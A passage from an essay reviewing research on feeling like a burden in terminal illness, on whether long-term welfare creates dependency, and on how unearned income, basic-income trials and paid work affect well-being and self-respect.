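Feeling like a burden to others is common near the end of life. A 2007 review by Christine McPherson, Keith Wilson and Mary Ann Murray found that it significantly troubled between 19% and 65% of terminally ill patients. The range is wide partly because researchers asked different questions of different patients. In a later study of 325 Taiwanese cancer patients, the share who felt they were a heavy burden rose from 52% to 65% as death approached. This increase is not surprising, since patients need more care as they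 weaken, but it means that a care scheme can't assume people will get used to being cared for.

Carers may not feel burdened even when patients think they are a burden. Valentino, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the anxiety, depression and perceived burden in advanced cancer*, interviewed 190 Brazilian patients and their family carers separately, up to five times over a year. They report that 142 patients, or 32.6%, felt like a burden to their family, but 142 is three quarters of 190, so the percentage must refer to answers pooled from all the interviews, with some patients counted more than once. Only one carer ever said that caring for the patient was a burden.

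That does not show the patients were mistaken. Two fifths of the carers had interrupted their work to provide care, and at the first interview 40% of carers had scores suggesting anxiety, compared with 32% of patients. Some carers may have found caring hard but worthwhile, and others may have been unwilling to call a dying husband a burden. Patients have good reason to doubt an exhausted carer's assurance that they are no trouble.

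Patients who felt like a burden were more anxious and depressed in every interview. At the first interview, their average depression score was 8.0, the level at which researchers suspect depression, compared with 5.0 for the others. Depression may also make people more likely to think they are a burden, so it is unclear how much relieving that feeling would reduce their distress.

### Burden and the wish to die

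Gudat, Ohnsorge and colleagues (2019), in *How palliative care patients’ feelings of being a burden to others*, studied 62 seriously ill patients in Switzerland through 248 interviews with them, their families and the staff. Half of the patients said, without being asked directly, that they felt like a burden:

| | Wished to die | Did not clearly wish to die |
|---|---|---|
| Felt like a burden | 18 | 13 |
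| Did not mention feeling like a burden | 12 | 19 |

Of the patients who felt like a burden, 58% wished to die, compared with 39% of the others, but with so few patients, a gap this size could be due to chance. The researchers also increasingly chose patients according to whether they wished to die, so these percentages are a poor guide to dying people in general.

The patients' comments are more informative than the counts, and reveal two main worries. Some patients feared for their carers, like a woman whose daughter-in-law had to get up at night to clean her and then go to work. Others felt they were no longer worth anything to their families. A woman with a brain tumour, who had looked after others all her life, prayed to free people from having to look after her. Only the second worry is directly about self-respect, though the two often went together.

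Feeling like a burden also kept some people from acting on a wish to die. A woman with pancreatic cancer remembered how much an earlier suicide attempt had hurt others and would not put them through it again. Gudat and colleagues found this restraint more common than a wish to die for the family's sake. Some patients believed that their families would suffer whether they lived or died.

People who say they want to die are often not asking for help to die. *A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death* (Borges, Hernández-Marrero and Martins Pereira, 2024) reviewed 26 studies and found that the reasons for the wish were mainly psychological, social and spiritual. It points out that many of these patients want carers to listen to them and discuss their feelings.

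Oregon publishes figures on people who go further. Its law lets terminally ill adults whom doctors expect to die within six months take a lethal drug that a doctor has prescribed. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) gives the concerns that doctors reported for the 400 people known to have died this way in 2025:

| Concern | 2025 | All years since 1998 |
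|---|---|---|
| Losing autonomy | 89% | 90% |
| Being less able to do enjoyable things | 89% | 89% |
| Loss of dignity (asked since 2003) | 65% | 69% |
| Losing control of bodily functions | 53% | 45% |
| Burden on family, friends or carers | 40% | 46% |
| Poor pain control, or fear of it | 37% | 30% |
| Cost of treatment | 6% | 6% |

These figures reflect what doctors believed was troubling their patients. Half of the doctors had known the patient for four weeks or less, and the Oregon Health Authority counts "don't know" as "no", so some concerns may be missing. A doctor going through a list might also record something the patient mentioned only in passing.

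Doctors could report several concerns for the same person, and we can't tell from the figures which concern mattered most, or whether anyone would have chosen to live longer if one had been absent. The figures also lack a comparison group of dying people who never asked for the drug. In general, 19% to 65% of terminally ill patients are troubled by feeling like a burden, so 40% is not unusually high. The figures are better evidence that losing control over one's life is a very common concern in this group, and more common than concern about the carer.

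### Chances to contribute

The most direct remedy is to let recipients give something back. In a 2003 diary study of couples by Marci Gleason and colleagues, people tended to be in a better mood on days when they gave support as well as received it. Giving may have improved their mood, but a good mood may also have made them more able to give.

Carolyn Schwartz and Meir Sendor reported in 1999 on five people with multiple sclerosis who regularly telephoned other patients to listen and offer support. The callers improved more than the people they called, including in self-esteem and confidence. This is only a promising sign, because there were just five callers and the researchers had chosen them for the role. But the study does show that people with a serious illness can be useful to someone other than the person who cares for them.

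A carer may not need anything the recipient can offer, so it can be more practical for the recipient to help someone else. A man whose wife cares for him may be unable to lift her shopping but able to help a neighbour's son with algebra. If Stark is right that self-respect depends on having something to offer a shared scheme of cooperation, the algebra lesson should support his self-respect even though it doesn't repay his wife. Greenberg's theory gives less reason for optimism, since the man still owes her.

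The contribution has to be real. If staff in a care home ask a resident to fold napkins and then refold them in the kitchen, she will probably find out and learn what they think of her. The contribution also has to be voluntary. A scheme that makes meals depend on folding napkins turns a chance to contribute into a requirement, and it excludes people who are too ill to meet it.

### Paid help and reassurance

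Paying carers is another way to deal with the debt. A wage repays the nurse for her night shift, and the patient's wife can sleep. Some of the Swiss patients were relieved when their families accepted outside help. Others refused it because they thought strangers in the house would be hard on their relatives, so a service that sends five different nurses a week may spare the family some of the care but burden them with the visits.

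Wages also move the cost to somebody else. An 87-year-old man with lung cancer told hospice staff every morning that he was a burden to society because he no longer produced anything and only cost money. He felt this way even though he lived alone and was not exhausting a wife who cared for him. Public funding did not relieve his sense of being a burden, though it may help people who feel they have paid for their care through taxes.

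When patients feel they are a burden, family carers usually tell them they are not. In one Swiss couple, a man with motor neurone disease wept after wetting himself and said it would soon be time for him to go. His wife told him that the accident was over and was no reason to die. Her answer addressed the burden on her, but he may have been mourning the loss of control over his own body.

*Self-perceived Burden for People with Life-threatening Illness*, a review of nine interview studies with 219 patients, found that patients feel like more of a burden when they are unsure what their carers think and how much care they will need later. This suggests that carers could reassure them better by talking openly about both. A wife could tell her husband which parts of caring for him she finds hard, which she doesn't mind, and who will take over if she can't manage the nights. This is more believable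 than denying that there is any strain, and it lets him help her plan.

Small changes in how carers behave may also help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention and coping strategies for self-perceived burden of patients with cancer*, cite a Japanese survey that asked bereaved relatives, rather than patients, what was useful. About half thought it very useful to relieve symptoms that kept the patient from being active (53%) and to remove urine and stools quickly from sight (52%). Slightly fewer thought it very useful to support patients' efforts to care for themselves (45%) and to ask "Is there anything I can do for you?" rather than "What do you need me to do?" (42%).

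The evidence for formal treatments is weak. Chen and colleagues found 13 studies of interventions, seven of them randomised trials. Most reported that patients felt like less of a burden after exercise, relaxation, mindfulness, health education or a combination of these. But researchers are more likely to publish successes, more than half of the 30 studies in the review came from China, and many treatments had so many parts that nobody can tell which one worked.

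A trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question distressing thoughts, found little benefit for patients overall, perhaps because thoughts such as "my illness is wearing my wife out" are often true. None of the 13 interventions gave direct help to carers, although reducing the carer's work seems the most obvious way to make a patient feel less of a burden.

### If the carer bore no cost

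If a carer never got tired, gave up no job and needed no wage, the daughter-in-law could sleep through the night, and the patient's guilt about waking her should disappear. A little indirect evidence supports this. *‘Burden to others’ as a public concern in advanced cancer* reports a survey of the public in seven European countries. Answers differed a good deal by country, and people who lived alone were less concerned about becoming a burden, after allowing for age. They may have had nobody to exhaust, but they may also have been more independent to begin with.

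Theories of indebtedness disagree about how much of the debt would remain if helping cost the helper nothing. In Greenberg's formula, the old man whose lift to hospital cost his neighbour nothing still owed 6 of the original 8 units, because the lift was worth just as much to him. In Gao and colleagues' formula, a recipient feels no guilt or obligation when the helper spends nothing and expects nothing, but also perceives no care and so has nothing to be grateful for. The shock experiment can't show which formula is right, because helpers who spent more usually also spared the student more pain, and no stranger gave valuable help without spending anything.

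A recipient might reasonably reject the second formula, since people can tell that somebody cares from their attention and patience as well as their sacrifices. But if sacrifice is part of the evidence, care that required no sacrifice would deprive recipients of one way to learn that they matter to someone.

Other distress has little to do with the carer's workload. A dying man's wife will grieve for him even if caring for him doesn't exhaust her. Someone who feels useless because others do everything for her would feel no more useful if it took them no effort. She might feel less useful, because she could no longer save anyone trouble by buttoning her own blouse. The Oregon figures are consistent with this. Doctors reported loss of autonomy for 89% of patients and fear of being a burden for 40%, so for at least 49% they reported loss of autonomy without fear of being a burden.

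A home-care service could randomly offer some families a paid carer every night, some patients a useful role such as telephoning other patients, and some households both. It could then ask patients how worried they were about their carers and, separately, whether they felt they still had something to offer. If night care reduced the worry but did not change whether patients felt they had something to offer, the service would know that relieving the carer was not enough.

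## Checking whether long support creates dependency

Critics of welfare have often argued that its worst harm develops slowly. In 1904 the American social worker Robert Hunter wrote that a person who comes to live on relief loses his self-respect, "the backbone of character", and sometimes all capacity for sustained effort. Arthur's *Welfare dependency*, a history written for the Australian Parliament, traces this fear from the English poor laws to modern debates about dependency.

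The claim that long support creates dependency can mean three different things. The first is that benefits can make work pay so little that sensible people avoid it. The second is that years on benefits weaken people's will to support themselves. The third is that children learn from their parents to rely on benefits. Any of these could be true without the others, and only the second directly concerns self-respect.

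### Murray's couple and Mead's obligations

In *The War on Poverty*, an essay condensed from his book *Losing Ground*, Murray (1984) imagined an American couple, Harold and Phyllis, who have just left school and are expecting a child. In 1960 Phyllis could get $64 a week in welfare (in 1980 dollars), but would lose all of it if Harold lived with her. He could earn $111 in a laundry, so he took the job. By 1970 welfare, food stamps and medical cover were worth $134 a week, about as much as the laundry paid, and Harold could live with her as long as they didn't marry. If he worked, they would have $270 a week unmarried and $136 married. Murray presents the couple as behaving sensibly in both years, with only the rules changed.

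Murray also argued that by trying to remove the shame of being on welfare, officials removed the pride people took in badly paid work. If welfare carried no stigma, he asked, "how was one to take pride in not being on welfare?" He thought a man who stuck at a dull job came to look like a "chump". This argument concerns workers' self-respect rather than recipients'. If Murray is right, workers' pride depends partly on recipients' shame, so a designer of aid can't fully protect the self-respect of both groups. But he did not measure how either group felt.

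Charles Murray's main evidence that welfare creates dependency was the share of Americans who would have been poor without government support. It fell from about a third in 1950 to 18% in 1968, then rose to 22% by 1980, even though spending had grown enormously. David Ellwood and Lawrence Summers replied in 1986 that inflation had reduced the value of welfare benefits for much of the 1970s, while single-parent families kept becoming more common. If generous benefits were causing that increase, it should have slowed.

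The political scientist Lawrence Mead blamed permissiveness rather than generosity. In *Beyond Entitlement*, he argued that programmes required almost nothing of recipients in return for benefits, although other Americans would accept them as equals only if they worked. He believes that poor people mostly share conventional values but feel too helpless to live by them. In *Making Welfare Work*, his testimony to Congress, Mead (2013) praised the reforms of the 1990s for requiring recipients to "work alongside the taxpayers".

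Mead's argument depends on how onlookers view compulsory work. Cato Institute's *Losing Ground Two Years Later* describes a man raking leaves in a park to keep his benefit. In its account, middle-class drivers are glad to see a loafer made to work, and his friends laugh at him for having "so little self-respect". Mead himself doubts that supervision changes people's attitudes for long after it ends.

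### How "dependency" became an insult

In *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994), Fraser and Gordon questioned the word "dependency", which both men relied on. In England before industrialisation, a dependant was someone who worked for somebody else. Nearly everyone did, so there was no shame in it, and "an independency" meant enough property to live on without working. When working men later demanded the vote, they claimed that earning a wage made them independent, which left paupers, slaves and housewives as the dependants.

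In the 1890s, American reformers began to say "dependent" instead of "pauper" to spare poor children the stigma. They later extended the word to adults, and it soon carried the same stigma as "pauper." A government that renames a benefit to make it respectable should expect the new name to become stigmatized too.

Fraser and Gordon's main complaint is that people slide from one meaning of "dependency" to another, and so assume, without further evidence, that a woman who depends on a benefit for her income has a dependent character. Many recipients objected instead to officials supervising them and prying into their lives. Edward Sparer, a lawyer for the welfare rights movement, said that claimants were really "dependent on the whim of the caseworker", and he proposed enforceable rights as the remedy. Disabled people who demanded control of their own care made much the same point about equal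 standing.

However, the history of the word "dependency" can't show whether years on benefits change people. Fraser and Gordon accept that being on welfare may demoralise many recipients.

Murray's definition of dependency makes the claim about character hard to test. In 1986 he called dependency "a state of mind as much as it is an economic plight". A paralysed man living entirely on a disability cheque might not be dependent in this sense, while a full-time worker in a subsidised flat might be. Researchers who count months on benefits are therefore not measuring dependency as Murray defines it.

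### The arithmetic of a benefit trap

The claim about money is much easier to check. Suppose a woman gets £200 a week in benefits and could work 20 hours a week at £12 an hour. She would earn £240 and pay 20% of it in tax, which leaves £192. The government also withdraws some of her benefit for each pound she earns before tax:

| Benefit withdrawn per £1 earned | Benefit left | Total income | Gain from working | Gain per hour |
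|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £200 | £392 | £192 | £9.60 |
| 50p | £80 | £272 | £72 | £3.60 |
| 67p (two thirds) | £40 | £232 | £32 | £1.60 |
| £1 | £0 | £192 | −£8 | −40p |

Until the benefit runs out, the share of each extra pound she keeps is

1 − tax rate − withdrawal rate

so at a withdrawal rate of 50% she keeps 30p. Bus fares and childcare could easily take the rest. The figures are invented, but the two highest withdrawal rates are real. According to Murray, American welfare took back every dollar a mother earned in 1960, and two thirds of her earnings above the first $30 in 1970. For a mother already on welfare, then, work paid better under the later rules. What got worse was the comparison between welfare and a low wage, and between marrying and living together.

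A woman can be caught in this trap without any flaw in her character. She might take the job for £1.60 an hour because she values earning her own living. But the trap could still affect her aims. At the highest withdrawal rate, her income hardly depends on what she does, which is close to what Seligman and Maier meant by a lack of control.

If the withdrawal rate falls from £1 in the pound to 50p, her benefit runs out when she earns £400 a week instead of £200. The government then has to pay many more people, and some of them may work less because they now face withdrawal too.

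### Short spells and long-term recipients

A constant number of households on welfare is no evidence of a dependent caste, because the households could be different each year. An article published by the Cato Institute makes this point about the writer Martin Anderson, who concluded that the American welfare system had created such a caste because about a tenth of households always seemed to be on welfare.

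In a 1983 study, Mary Jo Bane and David Ellwood followed individual families instead. About half of all spells on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main American cash benefit for poor families, ended within two years. But about half of the people receiving it at any moment were in spells that would last eight years or more.

Most spells of aid can be short even when most people receiving aid at any one time are in long spells. Suppose ten families in a town join the rolls every January, and eight leave after one year while two stay for ten. Then 80% of spells are short. But once this has gone on for ten years, the rolls in any given year contain eight short-stay families and 20 long-stay families, two from each of the last ten Januaries. So 20 of the 28 families a caseworker sees (71%) are in ten-year spells.

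Official figures can mislead in the other direction, by making stays on aid look shorter than they will be. ASPE, the planning office of the American health department, reported that about half of the families on AFDC had been receiving it for no more than two years, but this counted only their current stay up to that point. In the invented town, 12 of the 28 families (43%) joined within the last two years, but four of those 12 will stay for ten years.

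Ellwood found in 1986 that over 40% of recipients returned to welfare after leaving it, so counting each period on welfare separately understates how long some people relied on it.

### Whether long receipt changes people

People who have been on welfare for years are less likely to leave in the next year than people who have just joined, but this can happen even if receipt doesn't weaken anyone's will to leave. In the invented town, no family changes, yet 80% leave after one year and none leave after the second, because the families who could leave quickly have already gone. Chay, Hoynes and Hyslop give the same two explanations in *A Non-Experimental Analysis of “True” State Dependence in Monthly Welfare Participation Sequences*: receipt may cause further receipt, or recipients may differ from the start.

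Noonan and Heflin's *Does Welfare Participation Affect Women's Wages?* reduced this problem by comparing the same women at different times. Time on welfare without a job lowered their later wages about as much as other breaks from work did. This suggests that being out of work lowered their wages, rather than the benefit itself. But women who worked while on welfare did not get the wage growth that work usually brings.

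In the 1990s, a Canadian trial called the Self-Sufficiency Project tested whether long-term welfare recipients could still respond to an opportunity. It randomly offered some single parents who had been on welfare for at least a year a large wage supplement, for up to three years, if they left welfare and worked at least 30 hours a week. *Making Work Pay* (Michalopoulos et al., 2002) reported that early in the second year, about 29% of those offered the supplement worked full time, compared with about 14% of those not offered it. Many recipients who looked settled on welfare were evidently willing to work when it paid. But most did not take up the offer, and the gap closed once the supplements ended, so a period of work did not create a lasting habit.

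America's 1996 welfare reform provided a harsher test by making young people on disability benefits face a strict new medical review if they turned 18 after a certain date in August that year. In *Does Welfare Inhibit Success?* (2016), Manasi Deshpande compared young people who turned 18 on either side of that date. Those who lost the benefit earned back only about a third of the lost income. If support had been holding them back, removing it should have raised their earnings more than that, even allowing for their disabilities.

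The reform also coincided with a steep fall in the number of families on cash welfare. The economist Jeffrey Grogger found that the strong economy, the falling real value of benefits and a more generous tax credit for low earners were the main reasons fewer families joined. He found that families left mainly because of the economy and the reform, and that the reform had its greatest effect on long spells on welfare. But a Cato Institute analysis by critics of welfare concluded that the reform had not made former recipients self-sufficient.

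### Parents and children

Children of recipients often become recipients, but they may also share their parents' poverty, illnesses and local job market. Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kostøl and Magne Mogstad (2014) found a way to separate the effect of parents' benefits from these other influences in Norway. As IZA's *Like father like son* explains, Norwegians who are refused disability benefits can appeal to a randomly assigned judge, and some judges are much more generous than others. Whether a borderline applicant gets the benefit therefore depends partly on which judge hears the case.

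Suppose a strict judge allows 10% of appeals and a lenient one allows 30%, and the share of children who later claim disability benefits is 1.2 percentage points higher among the lenient judge's families. The choice of judge changed the decision for only 20 in every 100 families, so among those families an award raises the share of children claiming by 1.2 ÷ 0.2, or 6 points.

Dahl and colleagues also found an effect of six points over the first five years, using 14,722 parent-child pairs. After ten years the effect had grown to 12 points. This is strong evidence that an award to a parent makes the child more likely to claim, but it applies only to borderline cases. Monique de Haan and Ragnhild Schreiner estimated in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Welfare Dependency* (2025) that the average effect across the whole Norwegian population is substantially smaller.

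When families move from one benefit to another, they can appear to have stopped depending on aid. Robert Hartley, Carlos Lamarche and James Ziliak reported in 2022 that the 1996 US welfare reform at least halved the effect of a mother's receiving cash welfare on her daughter's chance of receiving it. When they counted other benefits as well, they found no such reduction.

None of this shows that the children have less self-respect. A son may have learned from his father's case that an appeal can succeed, or he may be less ashamed to claim. A sick man who claims what the law allows him because he no longer thinks it shameful may have more self-respect than a neighbour who goes without.

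### Cash programmes in poorer countries

*Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in Honduras, Indonesia, Mexico, Morocco, Nicaragua and the Philippines, and found no systematic evidence that the money discouraged work. GSDRC's summary of an earlier version, published under the same title, gives combined results for the five most comparable trials: work inside the household fell by about one percentage point, and work outside it did not detectably change.

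The payments were worth only about 4% to 20% of household consumption, so most recipients still had to earn a living. The trials are good evidence against the belief that any regular cash makes poor people idle, but weak evidence about the effects of an income that covers everything. Basic-income trials and studies of lottery winners are a better guide to those effects.

### Self-esteem during long receipt

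Leaving benefits, finding work and gaining self-respect are different outcomes. A woman who loses her benefit and moves in with a violent former partner counts as a success in the welfare figures. A woman who takes a cleaning job may be prouder of herself, or she may find that her supervisor treats her with more contempt than any caseworker did.

Few studies have measured recipients' self-esteem over time. Marta Elliott (1996) followed 3,076 young white American women from 1980 to 1987 and found that receiving welfare tended to lower their self-esteem. Because she examined changes in self-esteem, the result does not just reflect women with low self-esteem being more likely to claim. But people usually go on welfare after a setback such as a separation or job loss, which can also lower self-esteem.

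In *Welfare participation and self-esteem in later life*, Krause found no overall link between receiving welfare and self-esteem in a national sample of older Americans. But men's self-worth fell substantially after they enrolled, as he had predicted, while women's did not change significantly. Both groups received welfare, so the benefit alone can't explain the difference. Men of that generation may have based more of their self-worth on earning a living.

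*Demographic Correlates of Self-Esteem Among Black and White AFDC Recipients* (Jayaratne, Chess and colleagues, 1980) found that work was also one of the main correlates of self-esteem for both black and white women on AFDC. This may be because confident women found jobs more easily, though *Does belief matter?* (Kozimor-King) gives some reason to doubt that self-belief decides who ends up on welfare. Among American women followed from 1979 to 2000, the link between self-belief and welfare receipt disappeared once Kozimor-King allowed for other differences.

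These studies are consistent with some recipients losing self-esteem, particularly those who expect to support themselves. They do not show that the loss grows with each year of aid, as Hunter and Murray feared. All the recipients also lived among people who worked for a living, so their self-esteem may have suffered from the comparison rather than from receiving unearned income.

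## Checking what income without work does to people

If welfare recipients think less of themselves, the cause could be other people's contempt or the unearned income itself. Comparing them with lottery winners helps to separate the two, because people rarely look down on winners for living on money they didn't earn. The comparison is imperfect because a winner owns her money and no official can cut it off, so she is hardly dependent.

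### Lottery winners

The popular belief that winning a lottery makes nobody happier owes much to a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident*, for example, cites it as showing that a lottery can't buy happiness. The study compared 22 winners, 22 non-winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the non-winners at 3.82. The winners took less pleasure than the non-winners in everyday things such as talking with a friend.

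The winners were slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 22 people in each group, the study could easily have missed anything short of a very large difference. The winners also reported their past happiness only after they had won, and may have misremembered it. The study therefore could not show that a large prize makes no difference. It also didn't show that people adapt to every change in their lives, since the paralysed group was clearly less happy (2.96).

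Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini ran a much better test in Sweden. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, describes their 2016 survey of 3,334 lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draws. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor (about $210,000). These large winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference had not faded after ten years. They were only slightly happier, and that difference could have been due to chance.

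Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency*, list the Swedish study among those that found no effect of winnings on mental health. This is more relevant to self-respect than the happiness result, because the mental health questions covered feeling important and being able to solve everyday problems, and Baderin and Barnes used similar questions to measure self-respect. The index also included anxiety and poor concentration, so it could have missed a small loss of self-worth, but it would probably have shown a widespread collapse.

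Most lottery winners kept working. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, used tax and employment records for about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. A prize of one million kronor, nearly six times the median yearly disposable income in 2000, cut the average working week by 1.3 hours, or 4%, and the share of people in work by about two percentage points. Winners' earnings fell at once and stayed lower for more than ten years, but they did not tend to change employer or occupation. A 2023 study of American winners by Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found larger reductions.

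The Swedish results are therefore mainly about people who have both a job and a fortune. They are good evidence that unearned wealth need not make people miserable, but they don't show much about what happens when it replaces work altogether.

### Heirs

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie wrote in 1891 that a parent who leaves a son enormous wealth "deadens the talents and energies of the son". In 1993 Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested this with American tax records. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000, though most people with large inheritances kept working. In 1994 Joulfaian and Mark Wilhelm found that inheritances had only small effects on how much heirs worked.

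These studies may miss the harm that worried Carnegie. A son who has always expected a fortune may choose an undemanding career at 20, so his working hours may not change when his father dies 30 years later. Heirs who do leave work may be near retirement or exhausted from nursing a parent, and a woman who gives up her job to paint has not necessarily lost any energy.

Much less is known about how heirs regard themselves. Therapists who treat rich families describe heirs who feel guilty and aimless and doubt that they could have achieved anything on their own. But contented heirs have little reason to see a therapist, and people who inherit nothing can feel aimless too. Without a comparison group, these accounts can't show whether the inheritance caused these feelings.

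### Basic-income trials

A basic income is a regular payment with no conditions attached. *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* describes a trial with unemployed people whom the government selected at random. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in two American states that the research organisation OpenResearch helped to run. Bohmann and colleagues studied a German trial funded by a charity, and *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) examines that trial's effects on work.

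| | Finland | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | €560 | $1,000 (comparison group got $50) | €1,200 |
| Length | 2 years (2017–18) | 3 years | 3 years (2021–24) |
| Recipients | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | 1,000 people on low incomes aged 21–40 | 107 people aged 21–40 who lived alone on below-average incomes |
| Work | About 6 more days of employment over one year | 1 to 2 fewer hours a week, and 3.9 points fewer people in the labour force | No detectable change in employment |
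| Well-being | More satisfied with life, less mental strain | Better in the first year only | Life satisfaction up 0.43 SD, mental health 0.31 SD, purpose in life 0.25 SD |

The Finnish payment replaced the minimum unemployment benefit, so the trial mostly tested what happens when people no longer have to meet conditions and can keep the money if they find a job. *Results of the basic income experiment* (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, 2020) warns that new rules for the unemployed in 2018 make the employment result hard to interpret. Fewer than a third of the recipients answered the well-being survey, and contented ones may have been more likely to reply. But official records, which don't depend on who replies, also suggest that well-being improved. According to *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, recipients used less psychiatric medication while the payments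 lasted, though this benefit largely faded afterwards.

The American recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small improvements in job quality. Excluding the payments, recipients' own incomes fell by about $1,800 a year, and their households' incomes fell by 29 cents for every dollar of payments.

The German results are far more favourable. They are also the most relevant to self-respect, because they include sense of purpose, which is close to having aims worth pursuing. Recipients felt more in control of their lives and spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends. They gave away 7% to 8% of the money (about €90 a month), so some of them became givers themselves.

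In a March 2026 update, Bohmann and colleagues reported that the gains had outlasted the payments. On an index combining mental health, purpose and life satisfaction, recipients scored 0.38 SD higher than the comparison group during the trial and 0.36 SD higher 18 months after the last payment. WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) gives a lower figure, with about 80% of the benefits remaining after more than a year. Recipients had saved about a third of the money, or about €14,400 each over three years, so many may still have had savings to draw on.

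It is unclear why the American payments did so little for well-being. Bohmann and colleagues point out that the average American recipient shared a household with two other people, while each German controlled the whole sum. Germans also have better public health insurance. But the German trial had only 107 recipients, all from a pool of about two million people who had volunteered for a basic-income study. The American trial was much larger, and I give its disappointing result at least as much weight.

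Neither trial shows what happens to people who live on a basic income alone. The German recipients kept working 40 hours a week on average, according to the broadcaster DW, and the organisers had excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits. Everyone also knew that the payments would stop. Someone who gives up a job for a three-year income will need another one afterwards, unlike someone with an income for life.

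### Marienthal

The textile mill that employed most people in Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, closed during the depression that began in 1929. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village over the following years and published their results in 1933. About three quarters of its families had nobody in regular work and lived mainly on small unemployment benefits.

The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. They borrowed fewer library books, although the library had stopped charging for loans. The researchers timed people walking down the main street and found that the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. The women had lost their wages but still had work to do at home. One of them told the researchers that she longed to go back to the factory, and *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues,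 2022) quotes her as saying, "It's not only for the money".

Jahoda later listed five things that a job provides besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a collective purpose, status and regular activity. She argued that people need all five and that few other institutions supply them together. If she is right, cash can replace a wage without replacing what the job did for a person's self-respect.

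Poverty is the obvious rival explanation. The researchers sorted families by attitude, from unbroken to apathetic, and the unbroken families had almost twice as much money per person as the apathetic ones. With a generous income, the villagers might have kept using their libraries.

A recent trial in the same place tested the effect of bringing work back. From 2020, the local employment service offered a guaranteed job to every long-term unemployed resident. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reports that nearly everyone accepted, and that participants gained a good deal on each of Jahoda's five points. But their incomes also rose by €153 a month, so this trial does not fully separate the effects of work and money either.

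### The same money with and without work

Hussam and colleagues did separate them, in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. Refugees there have no legal right to work, and only 11% of the people in the study had done so in the previous month. The researchers recruited 745 adults in 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned each block to one of three arrangements for eight weeks:

| Group | Blocks | Weekly pay | What people did |
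|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 83 | 450 taka on average (about $5.30) | Paid work three days a week, and a short weekly survey |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka | The weekly survey only |
| Comparison | 33 | 50 taka | The weekly survey only |

The workers walked round their block four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers explained that aid organisations would use the information to plan services. Staff checked the sheets for mistakes and could withhold pay for repeated poor work, although they rarely had to.

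Work raised scores on an index of mental and social well-being by 0.21 units relative to the comparison group. Cash alone raised them by 0.06, which could have been due to chance, and the difference between work and cash was highly significant. Workers were less depressed by 0.24 SD. They also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which suggests the benefits were real, since people can't easily fake a better memory to please an employer. Life satisfaction rose about as much with cash as with work, so a program designer who measured only life satisfaction would have seen no reason to offer jobs instead of cash.

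Hussam and colleagues thought the Rosenberg scale was unsuitable for people who had just fled a massacre, so they used a question that came unusually close to measuring self-respect. They asked refugees to think of the person who brought most value to their family, give that person a 10, and rank themselves. Workers ranked themselves 0.17 SD higher than people who got only cash. Men accounted for nearly all of this gap. They ranked themselves higher if they had work and lower if they got the cash without it, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The men had expected to provide for their families, and being paid to answer a few questions apparently reminded some of them that they weren't doing so.

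After eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at a wage that might be zero. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. Most of these people then chose the unpaid work over 200 taka (about $2.50, as much as the average refugee had saved) for answering a short survey. Those who turned down the money made up 55% of all the workers in the paper's detailed figures, but Hussam and colleagues put the share who would forgo cash at 66% in the published abstract.

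The researchers tested what made work valuable. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference, so a more predictable schedule does not seem to explain the benefit. A certificate that might have helped them find another job made no difference either. People who had been most idle before did not benefit more, which counts against relief from boredom as the explanation. Workers did feel worse the longer it had been since their last shift, so doing the work seems to have mattered as well as having a job. The clearest sign was the change in how valuable people felt to their families, which agrees with Stark's view that self-respect depends on having something to offer.

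This study is the best evidence in the field that money cannot replace everything a job provides. But the job was short, part-time and fairly pleasant. The refugees also had almost nothing else to do, whereas a Swedish lottery winner who quits work can join a choir, renovate a house or study law. The women in the study needed their husbands' permission to take part, so they may differ from other women in the camps.

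### Retired people

Not everyone needs a job to keep their self-respect, since most retired people manage without one. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied a survey that follows the same Germans from year to year. They found that unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after.

Jahoda's list can't easily explain this. A man who goes from unemployment to retirement at 65 gains no colleagues and no timetable, but nobody, including himself, now expects him to be looking for work. Hetschko and his co-authors conclude that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to live up to a norm. In 2003, Andrew Clark similarly found that unemployment in Britain hurt people less, particularly men, when more of those around them were also unemployed.

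Marienthal seems to contradict Clark, because almost everyone there was out of work and most were miserable. But the villagers were very poor, and they still thought of themselves as mill workers whose mill had closed. Having unemployed neighbours may not help much if they all believe they ought to be working.

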